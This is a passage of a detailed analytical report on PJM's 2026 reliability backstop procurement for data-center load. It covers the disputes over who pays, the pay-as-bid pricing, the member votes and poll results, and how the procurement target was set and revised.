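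The problem is the single clearing price. If demand from data centers raised it by $50 per MW-day, the 134,479 MW that PJM bought in December 2025 would cost about $2.5 billion more a year, and data centers would pay only for their own share of the capacity. Existing customers could therefore pay much more even if data centers covered the entire backstop bill. The price cap limits the increase for now, but continued demand from data centers could keep prices at the cap for longer.

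The monitor wanted data centers to bring their own generation. For those that did not, Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026) sets out an auction that would cover their demand plus the reserve needed to serve it. Data centers and power developers, rather than PJM, would make as many of the decisions as possible.

New Jersey's staff and the consumer advocates also wanted to remove data centers without their own capacity from the regular auction. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, instead proposed putting backstop buyers in a pool financially separate from the rest of PJM, but leaving all demand in the regular auction, where the new plants would also count as supply. The advocates said in March that they could support either the NRDC's design or the monitor's, so they evidently cared more about who bore the risk than about the exact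 structure.

Illinois's Citizens Utility Board warned that creating two markets could lead generators to abandon the regular one and sell to data centers at higher prices, leaving less supply for everyone else. Limiting the backstop to new plants would help, but owners of existing plants could still sign private contracts.

PJM was noncommittal at first. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Shields, told Utility Dive that PJM was grateful for the monitor's analysis and was discussing the issues with its members. In August, PJM accepted much of the argument. It proposed that the regular auction exclude new large loads without their own new supply from 2029/2030 onward, the American Public Power Association reported. The proposal was part of the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, the version of connect and manage that PJM filed at FERC.

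In the proposal, PJM accepted one of the consumer advocates' main demands. The advocates suggested using it to replace the backstop, provided that it took effect a year earlier. But on October 9, FERC rejected most of it. The commission found that the curtailment plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

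### State regulators and the two-phase plan

The Organization of PJM States (OPSI) represents the utility commissions of 13 states and the District of Columbia. In March, OPSI (2026) asked PJM to require new loads above 50 MW to contract privately for capacity or buy it through the backstop. The rule would apply to loads starting service on or after June 1, 2027. Loads without new capacity would come under connect and manage. OPSI also wanted PJM to assign the costs as directly as possible and to tell the states whether each large load had bought capacity.

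PJM's board partly met the request for information. In its July decision, PJM (2026) promised a registry of large loads, with data that utilities would have to supply. Curtailment was harder to address. On June 30, OPSI (2026), the organization of state commissions, told the board that it had regarded PJM's earlier connect and manage proposal as a "fundamental pillar" of the response to large loads. FERC later found that the proposal intruded on state authority.

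New Jersey's staff supported the April plan's six months of matchmaking. In PJM's *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement Survey Responses*, they said private deals would leave fewer data centers in the central procurement, where utilities would face more risk and higher costs. The states also needed the time to prepare, and the staff planned to use it to coordinate with utilities and policymakers. PJM eliminated most of that time when it moved the central procurement up to September, and restored it only when it postponed the purchase to March 2027.

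The staff's smaller request, for a summary of the replies to the April questionnaire, got a quicker result when the consultant's slides appeared in May.

Virginia's energy office also supported the two phases, but it worried that Virginians would pay for distant plants whose power could not reach them.

NRDC and the Sustainable FERC Project, which answered the April survey together, were more enthusiastic and called the plan "really thoughtful". They considered direct contracts the best way to reduce cost and risk to other customers. Their main condition was that PJM separate costs by state where a utility's territory crosses a state line. American Electric Power, for example, operates in Ohio, West Virginia and Virginia, and each state has its own regulator. If PJM sent one bill for the whole territory, a regulator could not accurately assign its state's share to the data centers there.

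They also asked whether PJM could devise a common way to divide the bill among customers, so that 13 states and the District would not each need their own. A respondent in the March comments (PJM, 2026) made a similar point about state borders, citing the Allegheny Power zone, which covers parts of four states. PJM's October amendment still assigns costs by zone.

PJM was more accommodating toward states that had already arranged new supply. Under the board's July decision, PJM would lower its target to account for new plants in a utility's approved long-term resource plan, to avoid buying twice for the same demand. After a group of state legislators wrote to PJM about the decision, its chief executive replied on August 10 that such adjustments respected state programs (PJM, 2026).

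### New Jersey's objection to pay-as-bid

PJM expected to save money by paying each winner its own bid. New Jersey's staff doubted this because they thought owners would bid what they expected the most expensive winner to charge, particularly if there was little competition.

Suppose PJM needs three plants of equal size, whose owners require $350, $450 and $550 per MW-day. In the regular auction, all three would receive $550. If PJM instead pays each owner's bid, and the owners bid what they need, the average falls to $450. But the owner of the cheapest plant has no reason to ask for $350 if $540 will also win. If everyone reasons this way, PJM pays almost as much as in the regular auction and no longer learns what the plants cost. New Jersey's staff also raised this loss of transparency.

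PJM conceded the main point in July, when its witness, Danielle Croop, told FERC that under pay-as-bid "sellers are more likely to offer the expected clearing price". PJM kept the method because the winning projects would differ in their opening dates, contract lengths and accreditation, and a common price would require complex and subjective adjustments. It also argued that pay-as-bid removes one kind of manipulation. With no common price, an owner of several plants cannot hold one back to raise the price paid to the others. PJM proposed no direct checks on sellers' market power and relied instead on competition and a limit of $555 per MW-day on the average price.

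In August, Joint Consumer Advocates' *Protest, Motion to Reject, and Alternative Request for the Imposition of Conditions* (2026) compared the backstop unfavorably with the regular auction, which limits individual offers and is overseen by the market monitor. The advocates also doubted that competition would be strong. By then, PJM planned to rank projects by opening date first and price second, and only about 80 of the 397 projects in the questionnaire could supposedly open in time for 2028/2029. Some of these might be restarts or upgrades that cost far less than $555, but their owners would have little reason to bid low.

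PJM took the $555 price from the regular auction, where it would have been the maximum for 2028/2029 without the price collar. It reasoned that customers should not pay more for a 15-year commitment than for a single year. The advocates said customers should pay considerably less, because a long guarantee reduces the seller's risk and a price that reflects one year's shortage should not last 15 years. They were right that sellers benefit from a guarantee, but they did not propose a lower figure.

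The advocates were less convincing about the use of an average price. In their example, PJM buys 5,000 MW at an average of $555, but plants totaling 1,000 MW that had bid $400 never open. The average for the remaining plants rises to $593.75, an increase the advocates valued at about $850 million over 15 years. However, customers would be paying for 1,000 MW less, so their total bill would fall. The harm is that they would lose the cheapest capacity and still be short of power.

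### The August protest and what came of it

The Illinois Commerce Commission filed comments at FERC on August 19, questioning whether it would have the data to match each large customer with its supplier. The consumer advocates filed their protest two days later. The District of Columbia's advocate had joined the group, but Pennsylvania's, which had signed the March paper, did not sign the protest.

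The Joint Consumer Advocates asked FERC to reject the plan and order either a subscription model or an earlier start for connect and manage. If FERC approved the backstop, they wanted it to limit the contracts to five years. PJM had said that private contracts of only five years would address the shortfall, and it was willing to reduce its target to account for them, so the advocates saw no reason to make other customers pay for 15-year contracts. PJM had cited the 15-year term in the January principles.

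The advocates estimate that 15 years at the full target would cost $20.8 billion. That estimate is on the high side, because plants that opened after 2028 would get shorter contracts and part of the money would come through the regular auction. If the auction price stayed at $325, the top-up would account for about $8.6 billion.

PJM had accepted that five years was enough for reliability, but developers also have to finance their plants. Most of the supply projects in the questionnaire needed longer contracts, so a five-year limit would probably drive them away. Others on the consumer side had suggested longer terms in February, with New Jersey's staff proposing seven years as a starting point and NRDC about ten.

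The advocates' other conditions included a lower target if data centers were canceled or delayed, an exemption for load-serving entities without large customers, and a pause in charges while a state finished its own rules. They also suggested that FERC review the winning sellers' costs.

On September 29, FERC accepted PJM's proposal but suspended it for five months, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*. It ordered a paper hearing, which relies on written arguments, on how to divide the costs, what companies would owe if they left PJM, and how much collateral load-serving entities had to post. The hearing did not cover the length of the contracts or the pay-as-bid method.

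PJM's amended plan of October 29 kept the 15-year maximum and the $555 average. But PJM Inside Lines reported that PJM would recalculate the shortfall with newer information and require utilities to report firm growth in large loads. These changes come close to the advocates' request for a target that reflects canceled projects. PJM moved further from the demands on exemptions by eliminating the one for municipal utilities and cooperatives.

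Consumers for a Better Grid, a coalition of consumer groups, said in a statement on November 2 that FERC's October ruling on connect and manage had left consumers facing another year of "punishing electricity prices". It also accused PJM's members of voting to give themselves a veto over the states in a proposed reform of PJM's governance. It called on FERC to reject the proposal and give the states a formal role.

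## What utilities and power plant owners said

The consumer advocates wanted data centers to pay, but the April plan left utilities to set the amount for their areas and pay the bill first. Many utilities did not want to do this. They said they had no legal way to charge the cost to data centers alone, and they feared that their other customers would owe the money if a data center never opened. Power plant owners were more divided. Some wanted PJM to start buying as soon as possible, while others had more to lose from changes to the regular auction, which pays for their existing plants.

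### Why utilities did not want the contracts

Several PJM states have separated delivering power from selling it. In these "restructured" states, the utility owns the local wires, but a customer can buy power from another company, which then becomes the load-serving entity and receives PJM's capacity bill. A utility can therefore connect a data center without selling it electricity.

PPL Electric Utilities, which serves part of Pennsylvania, responded to a poll that PJM held in May. In its comments, published in PJM's *CIFP* (2026), PPL said utilities had no way to charge the cost to large customers, so all customers would share it by default. Utilities in restructured states couldn't require data centers to buy power from them, and state law barred them from taking on the risks of buying and selling power. PPL warned that utilities might have to cut PJM's target for their areas to zero to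 protect themselves. If many did, PJM would have almost nothing to buy.

The sums were large enough to make this a real possibility. If a utility asks for 1,000 MW to serve a data center, and PJM signs contracts at $500 per MW-day while the regular auction clears at $325, the utility owes the difference, about $64 million a year, for up to 15 years, even if the company cancels the data center. But if the utility asks for nothing and the data center opens, its area could be short of power.

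East Kentucky Power Cooperative, which supplies local electric cooperatives in Kentucky, objected to any plan that made distribution utilities choose the procurement target. In the April survey published by PJM, it argued that FERC could not approve such a plan because the agency has no jurisdiction over those utilities or their facilities. Utilities do not make such a decision for any of PJM's existing markets. The customers and companies affected could challenge the utilities' choice in court or before a regulator.

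The cooperative also thought that all 13 states and the District of Columbia would probably have to change their laws or regulations. Utilities would need permission to take on the role, and approved tariffs or special contracts to make large loads pay for the whole commitment. Without these, the cooperative said, PJM could significantly harm utilities and their other customers.

Talen Energy, which owns a large fleet of power plants, agreed in the May poll that neither PJM nor FERC could legally charge distribution utilities directly, and wrote that the states would have to change their tariffs quickly. Talen's view carries some weight because the company supported the purchase and had no obvious reason to help utilities avoid the bill.

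Other companies were more concerned about business risk. AES, whose subsidiary Dayton Power & Light serves part of Ohio, complained that utilities would take on a huge liability with "only a promise to charge the Data Center". Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, a wholesale supplier to other cooperatives, said distribution utilities did not benefit from the contracts and should not bear their risks. It suggested that PJM sign a financial contract with each large load instead.

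Dominion was more sympathetic to PJM's aim. It acknowledged that utilities report the large loads that go into PJM's forecast but usually don't have to supply the capacity, so they have no "skin in the game". PJM's plan would fix this. But Dominion thought the plan would also make utilities unnecessary middlemen, who would have to collect commercially sensitive information and could face conflicts of interest.

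### How long utilities needed to prepare

The legal and regulatory part of PJM's April questionnaire drew only 12 submissions, which came from 11 utilities and covered seven states. The consultant's count of organizations includes no state commissions or energy offices.

According to PJM's summary, the utilities supported private contracts in principle but lacked the tariffs, cost recovery rules and regulatory approvals to take part. They said the main barriers were charging the costs to large loads, coordinating with regulators, and changing their credit and security arrangements. Some expected to be ready in 6 to 12 months, and others needed more than a year.

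These estimates were a serious problem for PJM's schedule. Counting from late May, even the fastest utilities would not be ready until about the end of November, but PJM had just moved the central procurement up to September. The later date of March 2027 gives some utilities enough time if they started work in the spring and their regulators cooperated. Those that needed more than a year would still miss it.

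### Who plant owners wanted PJM to bill

A power plant developer with a 15-year contract needs someone who will still be paying in the fifteenth year. The developer Geronimo Power preferred to charge data centers directly, but considered utilities the best alternative because they have permanent service territories and good credit. A data center can leave its power supplier after a few years, and the supplier can go bankrupt. Constellation also wanted the charges closely tied to utilities, because utilities connect large loads and report them to PJM, while a data center may change suppliers even before it opens.

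PPL thought the risk of customers switching was a reason to rely on contracts between data centers and their suppliers rather than involve utilities. NRG, which owns plants and also sells power to retail customers, suggested as a compromise that PJM could attach the charge to the data center's meter, so that whichever company supplied the site would pay. But NRG conceded that PJM would need another solution if the data center was never built, the case that worried utilities most.

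Competitive Power Ventures (CPV), a plant developer, said the most important thing was to hold the auction and get projects under construction, and that the discussion about costs could continue afterward. This would suit a developer with a guaranteed contract, but it would commit utilities and their customers to paying before they knew how the costs would be divided.

The May poll did not settle the argument over whom to charge. PJM received 82 responses: 16 from voting members, 56 from their affiliates and 10 from non-members. Sixty-seven percent could support charging load-serving entities, 61 percent distribution utilities, and 39 percent transmission line owners. Respondents could approve more than one option, and many evidently found both of the leading choices acceptable.

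However, the percentages are a poor measure of industry opinion. AES, Constellation, Dominion and NRG signed their comments on behalf of 44 companies in all. If PJM counted each company as a separate response, these four corporate groups accounted for more than half of the responses.

The respondents agreed more on other terms. Eighty-three percent could support ranking projects by average cost, and the same share could support giving priority to projects with early opening dates. Ninety-six percent wanted the collateral that sellers post to decline as their risks fell. Only 11 percent accepted PJM's April rule that sellers bear the full risk of changes in accreditation and cannot use another plant to make up a shortfall. Support rose to 56 percent if sellers could use a replacement plant.

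Only 39 percent of poll respondents could support a purchase designed to retain existing supply as well as attract new supply, even though Constellation and NRG, which have large existing fleets, took part. A test based on new accredited capacity had 71 percent support.

### The votes of June 30

PJM's members voted on the competing plans on June 30. The votes did not bind the board, but they showed how little support PJM's own plan had. Members endorsed only one of 13 proposals for the backstop and none of the 11 for connect and manage, according to Advanced Energy United's *PJM Bulletin*.

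PJM divides its members into five sectors and gives each sector equal weight. A proposal receives the fraction of yes votes in each sector, leaving out abstentions, and needs a total of about 3.335 out of 5 to pass. PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2026) gives these figures for the plan written by PJM's staff:

| Sector | Yes | No | Abstain | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 3 | 7 | 0 | 30.0% |
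| Electric distributors | 2 | 15 | 3 | 11.8% |
| Generation owners | 8 | 7 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Other suppliers | 6 | 5 | 4 | 54.5% |
| End-use customers | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **19** | **51** | **9** | **1.496 of 5** |

PJM won less than half the support it needed. Even unanimous votes from plant owners and other suppliers would have raised the total to only about 2.4. The end-use customer sector, which includes industrial companies and nine public consumer advocates, unanimously rejected the plan.

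Most of the large utilities vote as transmission owners. Exelon, PPL, Duquesne Light and Duke voted against the plan, as did East Kentucky Power Cooperative and Monongahela Power, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy. The three votes in favor came from Dominion's Virginia utility, PSEG's New Jersey utility, and Appalachian Power, which belongs to American Electric Power (AEP).

But Dominion and PSEG were not necessarily satisfied with PJM's plan. Both had helped write a competing proposal, along with East Kentucky, Exelon, Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, PPL and the Ohio cooperative Buckeye Power, according to PJM's *Draft Minutes* (2026). Members voted on each proposal separately and could support several, so a yes vote for PJM's plan may have meant only that a company found it acceptable.

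The utilities and the Data Center Coalition wrote the proposal that passed. Its subscription model solved the utilities' main problem because it would charge only those who asked for capacity. The proposal also limited how far new plants could be from the data centers they would serve, to avoid leaving an area short of power after its customers had paid for new supply. Utility Dive reported that the Natural Resources Defense Council praised this "common sense" plan. *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions* (Aton, 2026) described the result as a rejection of the staff's proposals in favor of one promoted by the industry group of the largest technology companies. That description is accurate but understates the utilities' part in writing the plan.

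Plant owners split 8 to 7 on PJM's plan. CPV, Invenergy and EDP Renewables, which develop new projects, voted for it. Companies that own existing plants were divided. Constellation and NRG voted against the plan, Vistra's subsidiary Dynegy abstained, and Talen and Parkway Generation, which each have more than 3,000 MW in PJM, voted for it.

Plant owners supported PJM's version of connect and manage by 11 to 3, but transmission owners opposed it by 8 to 2 and electric distributors by 16 to 1 (PJM, 2026). By then, PJM had dropped its demand for mandatory curtailment and instead proposed a registry of large loads, with the states deciding which customers to cut off.

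### The July poll

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, then asked PJM to poll its members again, using questions that FERC had written. Advanced Energy United called this intervention unprecedented. The poll closed on July 10, after the board had already begun to prepare its filing. Between 61 and 67 members answered each question, out of more than 500 that had been eligible to vote in June. These are the results, from PJM's *CIFP* (2026):

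| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is a registry of large loads needed to make data centers pay? | Yes 54, no 12 |
| How should PJM set the amount to buy? | Voluntary subscriptions 51, shortfall in the regular auction 15 |
| Who should assign the costs to large loads? | Utilities with state authorities 23, PJM 19, load-serving entities with state authorities 19 |
| What should be the maximum price? | No cap 36, the regular auction's maximum without the price collar 15, a higher cap 11, the price collar's maximum 2 |
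| Who should set the rules for cutting off large loads? | PJM 57, individual states 9 |
| When should large loads without new capacity be cut off? | Before demand response 44, after it 21, at the same time as other customers 2 |
| Should new supply be near the large loads? | Match their location 39, limit supply from outside the eastern areas to 500 MW 11, no requirement 16 |
| Should large loads stay in the regular auction? | Keep them 29, exclude all of them 27, exclude only the part that causes a shortage 7 |

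Some respondents had coordinated their answers. PJM received eight identical comments supporting the joint utility plan, and other comments were repeated word for word four, five or seven times. Subscriptions would still have won by 43 to 15 without eight of their votes, but the board rejected subscriptions later that month.

The members preferred no price cap, but several respondents made this conditional on letting buyers state how much they were willing to pay, or on not forcing anyone to buy. A respondent who supported a cap pointed out that PJM's plan to rank projects by opening date could lead it to choose a plant due in 2031 at the maximum price over one due in 2032 at half that price.

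Members overwhelmingly wanted a registry to identify the data centers but were almost evenly divided over who should bill them, which made the cost issue difficult to resolve. A large majority also wanted PJM to set the rules for curtailment. One respondent explained that a state could otherwise protect its own data centers until PJM had to cut off customers in neighboring states. Another doubted that PJM had the authority to direct such cuts, and FERC's October ruling on the curtailment plan confirmed that doubt.

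### The effect on existing plants

The near tie over the regular auction concerned the income of every existing plant. The $0 offers from new plants with backstop contracts can lower the price for everyone else. The top-up protects the new plants from that drop, but not existing ones. If the price fell by $50 per MW-day, the owner of 1,000 MW would lose $18.25 million a year and might retire a plant that was already barely profitable, which would offset the supply PJM had gained from a new plant.

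This is unlikely to happen while the market is short of supply. If PJM buys only enough new supply to cover the unmet demand from data centers, and leaves that demand in the auction, the new plants fill a gap instead of replacing old ones. The danger is greater if PJM removes the data centers from the auction but keeps the new plants meant to serve them. Supply would then rise relative to demand, and the price could fall sharply.

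Twenty-nine of 63 poll respondents chose to keep large loads in the auction. The argument the poll gave for that option was that prices would continue to reflect the shortage and PJM would avoid losing more existing supply. In a comment on curtailment, one member opposed cutting off data centers before demand response unless PJM prevented the cuts from suppressing prices. Another wrote that the backstop's only advantage over the regular auction should be a longer term, and that it should have this only if PJM later added longer commitments to the auction.

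Consumer advocates objected to higher auction prices, and 27 respondents wanted to exclude all large loads. Both sides had a point, since the price that keeps an old plant open also goes to plants that would have stayed open for less.

### The opt-out for municipal utilities and cooperatives

Opposition to PJM's plan was especially strong among municipal utilities and cooperatives. In June, public power members voted against it by 14 to 2, with three abstentions. Eight of the 15 no votes among electric distributors came from very small utilities in New Jersey boroughs such as Lavallette and Milltown. Each of their votes counted as much as that of the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, a far larger utility in the region's busiest data center market.

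One respondent to the July poll argued for exempting such companies if they already had enough capacity. The respondent said that if PJM exempted self-supplying utilities because they were not short of capacity, it would be unfairly discriminating unless it also exempted every other load-serving entity with enough supply, including those that served new data centers.

PJM made a narrower concession in the plan it filed at FERC at the end of July, which allowed certain municipal utilities and cooperatives to opt out. This would protect a borough with no data centers from paying to supply data centers elsewhere. But as the consumer advocates warned in August, it could also let cooperatives with rapidly growing demand opt out.

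PJM removed this opt-out in its amended plan of October 29, PJM Inside Lines reported. PJM kept another opt-out for areas that commit to reducing their demand at peak times, but required the commitment to last at least five years.

PJM also gave utilities a smaller role than in April. They would have to report firm growth in large loads before bidding opened, but the charges would go to load-serving entities. This addresses much of PPL's objection but less of East Kentucky's, because PJM would still rely on distribution utilities for the figures that determine who pays. A company that is both the utility and the load-serving entity, as many cooperatives are, would still be charged.

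Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that the consulting firm ICF concluded the revised plan reduces the risks to utilities. By then, utilities had also lowered their forecasts of demand from large loads, which left much less capacity to pay for.

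## How much power to buy

PJM's target fell by more than half between April and July, mainly because PJM changed what it was measuring. It may fall much further before the purchase, because utilities expect less demand from data centers.

| Date (2026) | Target | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| April | 14.9 GW | Forecast growth in large loads from summer 2026 to summer 2029 |
| May | about 6 GW | Expected shortfall in the base capacity auction for 2028/2029 |
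| July | 6,831 MW | Actual shortfall in that auction |
| November | as little as 630 MW | Jefferies analysts' estimate after utilities cut their forecasts |

### From data center growth to an auction shortfall

To set the April target, PJM added up the growth it forecast in each area's large loads from summer 2026 to summer 2029. It stopped at 2029 because it considered its forecasts for later years less certain.

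This figure measured new demand rather than the shortfall in supply. It did not subtract any plants that would open by 2029 anyway, or the capacity PJM had already bought for some of the same data centers in the auction for 2027/2028. It also left out the reserve PJM needs on top of demand and any growth in demand from other customers. Utilities could correct some of this when they set the final amounts, but PPL had warned that they might protect themselves by asking for nothing.

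In May, PJM changed the basis for its target to the shortfall in its next base capacity auction, for 2028/2029. The consulting firm Aurora (2026) put the new target at about 6 GW and reported that policymakers had pushed back against the first plan. PJM's stated reasons for the change were the feedback and its board's January instruction to buy enough to meet the full reliability requirement.

The figure was lower because the new target stopped at 2028 instead of 2029, not because PJM expected fewer data centers. PJM now counted on private contracts to serve the growth after that. The change also took the main decision away from utilities, because the auction would now set the starting figure.

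### The July auction

On July 14, PJM (2026) announced that the auction had secured 138,318 MW at $325 per MW-day, the highest price the collar allowed. Utilities that supply themselves added 10,864 MW. The total of 149,182 MW was 6,831 MW below the requirement of 156,013 MW and left the region with a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of 20 percent. As with the first shortfall, this raised the risk of blackouts but did not necessarily mean they would happen.

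The capacity was worth $16.4 billion, the same as in the previous auction. Customers as a whole will pay less, because some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the market monitor's estimate that data centers accounted for nearly 40 percent of the $16.4 billion.

PJM bought 3,733 MW more than in the previous auction. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to higher accreditation and to owners holding back less of their capacity. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW, down from 774 MW. Demand response offers also fell slightly, from 7,938 to 7,714 MW before accreditation. Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026) quotes Julia Hoos, an analyst at Aurora, who warned of "an intervention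 doom loop" and said the result proved that the system was failing to attract either new plants or demand response.

The price cap again caused little of the immediate shortfall. Owners offered 139,595 MW in all, so even if PJM had accepted every offer, it would have been about 5,550 MW short. The cap may do more damage over time, and PJM acknowledged in its report that a cap can reduce investment.

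The requirement rose by 3,613 MW, and higher demand accounts for only about a third of that. PJM calculates the requirement by multiplying the forecast peak by a factor that adds the reserve and converts the result into accredited capacity. The forecast peak rose by 1,375 MW, to about 165,950 MW. The factor rose from 0.926 to 0.9401, which added about 2,340 MW. The factor rises when PJM gives plants better ratings, so the new ratings raised both the supply and the requirement. The shortfall therefore grew by only about 300 MW.

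The same factor can be used to estimate how a new forecast would change the target. If PJM lowers its forecast peak by 1,000 MW and changes nothing else, the shortfall shrinks by about 940 MW.

### Subtracting supply that is already on the way

The auction shortfall is only the starting figure, from which PJM planned to subtract new supply that buyers had already arranged. In its June proposal, PJM set out three kinds of deduction:

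- **Signed contracts.** The data center needs a service agreement with its utility, a start date in the 2028/2029 delivery year and a completed contract with a new source of supply.
- **State plans.** A utility can count new plants in a long-term plan that its state has approved, if the plants are in PJM's connection queue or under contract. It also needs a service agreement with a large load due to start that year.
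- **Demand cuts.** A data center can sign up as demand response. It must stay in the program through the 2032/2033 delivery year, or until it has a contract for new supply.

Some power sources that could not compete in the central procurement could still count as deductions from the target, such as those that share another plant's grid connection. Some projects use technology for which PJM has no standard rating for 2028/2029. Under PJM's *Draft Manual Language for Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), utilities and others would send PJM details of these projects so that it could estimate their accredited capacity.

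Suppose three projects in one area qualify for deductions. A data center has a contract with a new 500 MW gas plant, which PJM credits at 80 percent, or 400 MW. The local utility has a state-approved plan for new plants with 300 MW of accredited capacity. Another data center agrees to cut its use by 200 MW, which PJM credits at 92 percent, or 184 MW. The deductions total 884 MW and lower the regional target from 6,831 to 5,947 MW.

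But PJM also limits the deductions in each area to the large-load demand it forecasts there for summer 2028. If that demand is only 800 MW, the last 84 MW of deductions do not count and the target is 6,031 MW. An area with plenty of new supply cannot use the excess to offset purchases for data centers elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to keep a utility from claiming credit for plants that have nothing to do with data centers, but PJM may buy slightly more than the region needs, since the extra 84 MW would still help meet the regional shortfall.

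These deductions don't remove demand from data centers that never open. A company that cancels a project has no supply contract to show PJM, so the canceled demand stays in the shortfall, and under the July plan PJM could have bought capacity for it. Recalculating the shortfall would remove that demand, and PJM plans to do so under its October amendment, according to PJM Inside Lines.

### Why the target could fall to 630 MW

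Jefferies analysts correctly predicted in April that the target would fall, although the largest reduction so far came from PJM changing its method. By November, utilities had cut their forecasts of large loads, and the analysts thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland.

For lower forecasts alone to reduce the shortfall to 630 MW, the forecast peak for 2028/2029 would have to fall by about 6,600 MW, or 4 percent. New contracts and state plans could account for part of the reduction in the shortfall instead. The 630 MW figure is also the low end of what the analysts considered possible, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the new target.

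A reduction of this size would not be unusual, however. In January, PJM cut its forecast peak for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6 percent, Utility Dive reported. Without that cut, the July shortfall would have been about 11 GW, other things being equal. PJM also lowered its forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 GW, which reduced that year's shortfall from the 6,623 MW it had announced a month earlier to about 2.6 GW.

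PJM attributed the lower near-term forecasts to stricter vetting of planned data centers and to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. These revisions are good evidence for critics who say PJM's estimates for the next two or three years have been too high. If PJM had signed 15-year contracts for the entire first shortfall in December 2025, more than half of the need would have disappeared within weeks.

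### The gap PJM expects in the 2030s

PJM's main reason for buying more is that the shortage could reach 50 to 60 GW within a decade. The full 6,831 MW would cover about an eighth of that, and 630 MW about 1 percent.

PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), published in January, lowered the previous year's demand forecast through 2032 but raised it in the long term. Utility Dive reported that PJM now expected the summer peak to grow by 3.6 percent a year instead of 3.1 percent. The peak would reach about 222 GW in 2036, an increase of 65.7 GW in ten years. In its July filing at FERC, PJM said that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to Howland.

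Another 65.7 GW of peak demand would require about 62 GW of accredited capacity at the factor PJM used in July. That requirement is close to the projected gap, so PJM seems to assume that new plants will do little more than replace the ones that close. This assumption is too pessimistic as a prediction, because high prices and private contracts should get at least some of the 201.5 GW of projects in PJM's connection queue built. It is more useful as a warning of what happens if developers keep building as little as they have in the last two auctions.

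The long-term forecast matters even though the purchase is meant to cover the need in a single year, 2028/2029, because the contracts would run until 2043. If PJM buys 6 GW too much and demand grows by an average of 6.6 GW a year, the region will need the extra capacity about a year later, and the mistake will be fairly cheap. If that growth never comes, customers could be paying for the excess until the contracts end.

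How much power to buy therefore depends largely on whether the missing data centers are delayed or canceled. Lower forecasts through 2032 and higher ones afterward would be consistent with a delay. But utilities have the fewest signed agreements for those later years, and PJM chose not to use forecasts beyond 2029 for its first target.

### Data centers that are never built, or counted twice

PJM relies on utilities and load-serving entities to report the large loads they expect, then reviews the figures and adds them to its forecast of ordinary demand. A company looking for a data center site may ask several utilities for service and then build in only one place, or nowhere. Each utility may have received a legitimate request, but the regional total will still be too high.

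Data centers can also enter the forecast twice through PJM's model of ordinary demand. The model uses past consumption and economic data, which already reflect some growth in data centers. If PJM added the utilities' full figures to the model's result, it would count that growth again.

In slides from February, PJM (2026) described several safeguards. It reviewed the economic data to limit double counting, and compared the utilities' figures with national projections, which can show when local requests add up to more than the industry is likely to build. It also assumed that a data center would use only 70 percent of its final capacity unless there was support for a different figure, so a 1,000 MW project would normally count as 700 MW.

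These precautions are sensible, but the 70 percent rule corrects only for data centers that open and use less power than they requested. It still counts a 1,000 MW project that will never be built as 700 MW, when it should count as zero. The national comparison is more helpful, although it doesn't show which projects to remove.

In August, analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, raised much the same objection as the consumer advocates. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) criticized PJM for planning to sign long supply contracts without committed buyers. It also said that many data center developers had given up on PJM and were going elsewhere or planning to generate their own power. The cuts in utilities' forecasts are consistent with that claim, which came before Jefferies published its low estimate.

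### Does PJM undercount its existing plants?

SemiAnalysis also objected to PJM's estimate of supply. The firm spent six months rebuilding, from the outside, the model PJM uses to set its reserve and accredit plants. It concluded that PJM was overlooking 3.8 GW of dependable capacity at existing plants, equal to 56 percent of the July target.

Gas turbines produce more power in cold, dense air, and the analysts believe PJM gives plants too little credit for this in winter, when many of its riskiest hours occur. They also think PJM puts too much weight on breakdowns during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, because owners have had to protect their plants against the cold since then. They estimate that these errors cost customers about $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

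The physical claim about cold air is sound, and PJM did raise its ratings for 2028/2029. But in the July auction, better ratings raised the requirement along with the supply. A correction of 3.8 GW would reduce the target by the full 3.8 GW only if the requirement stayed the same. PJM would have to run its own model with the new assumptions to determine the actual reduction.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells its energy model to clients, and only they can use the live version of its PJM rebuild. The criticism may still be right, but state regulators would need an independent check before relying on it to cut the purchase by more than half.

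### The evidence that would settle the target

Signed service agreements are the best available evidence that a data center will open, especially if the company would owe a large payment for canceling. The most useful figure would be the total demand under such agreements for the 2028/2029 delivery year. PJM already requires an agreement before it deducts a private supply contract from the target, so it would be odd to use a weaker standard for the demand used to set the target.

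The 2027 load forecast should come closer to that standard. PJM (2026) said it would include large loads in the forecast's near-term years only if they had demonstrated a financial commitment, as the White House and the governors had requested in January. A large drop in forecast demand for 2028 would support Jefferies' estimate. If the forecast stays near its current level under the stricter rule, critics will find it harder to argue that the demand is imaginary.

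PJM can also check its past forecasts against actual demand. In June, PJM (2026) presented a report that does this for the large loads in its forecasts since 2023, with separate results for each utility that has reported such loads. The comparison depends on utilities supplying historical data, but where they have, PJM can see which ones regularly overestimate their large loads and treat their next figures with more caution.

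The recalculated target is due in late April 2027, a month after bidding closes. Developers will therefore have to bid without knowing whether PJM wants several thousand megawatts or several hundred.

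## Whether the power would be new, on time and deliverable

PJM's purchase will help only if the capacity would not have existed otherwise, comes online soon enough and can deliver power to the areas that are short of it. PJM wrote detailed rules on the first two conditions but left the third mostly to its ordinary grid planning.

### What counts as new

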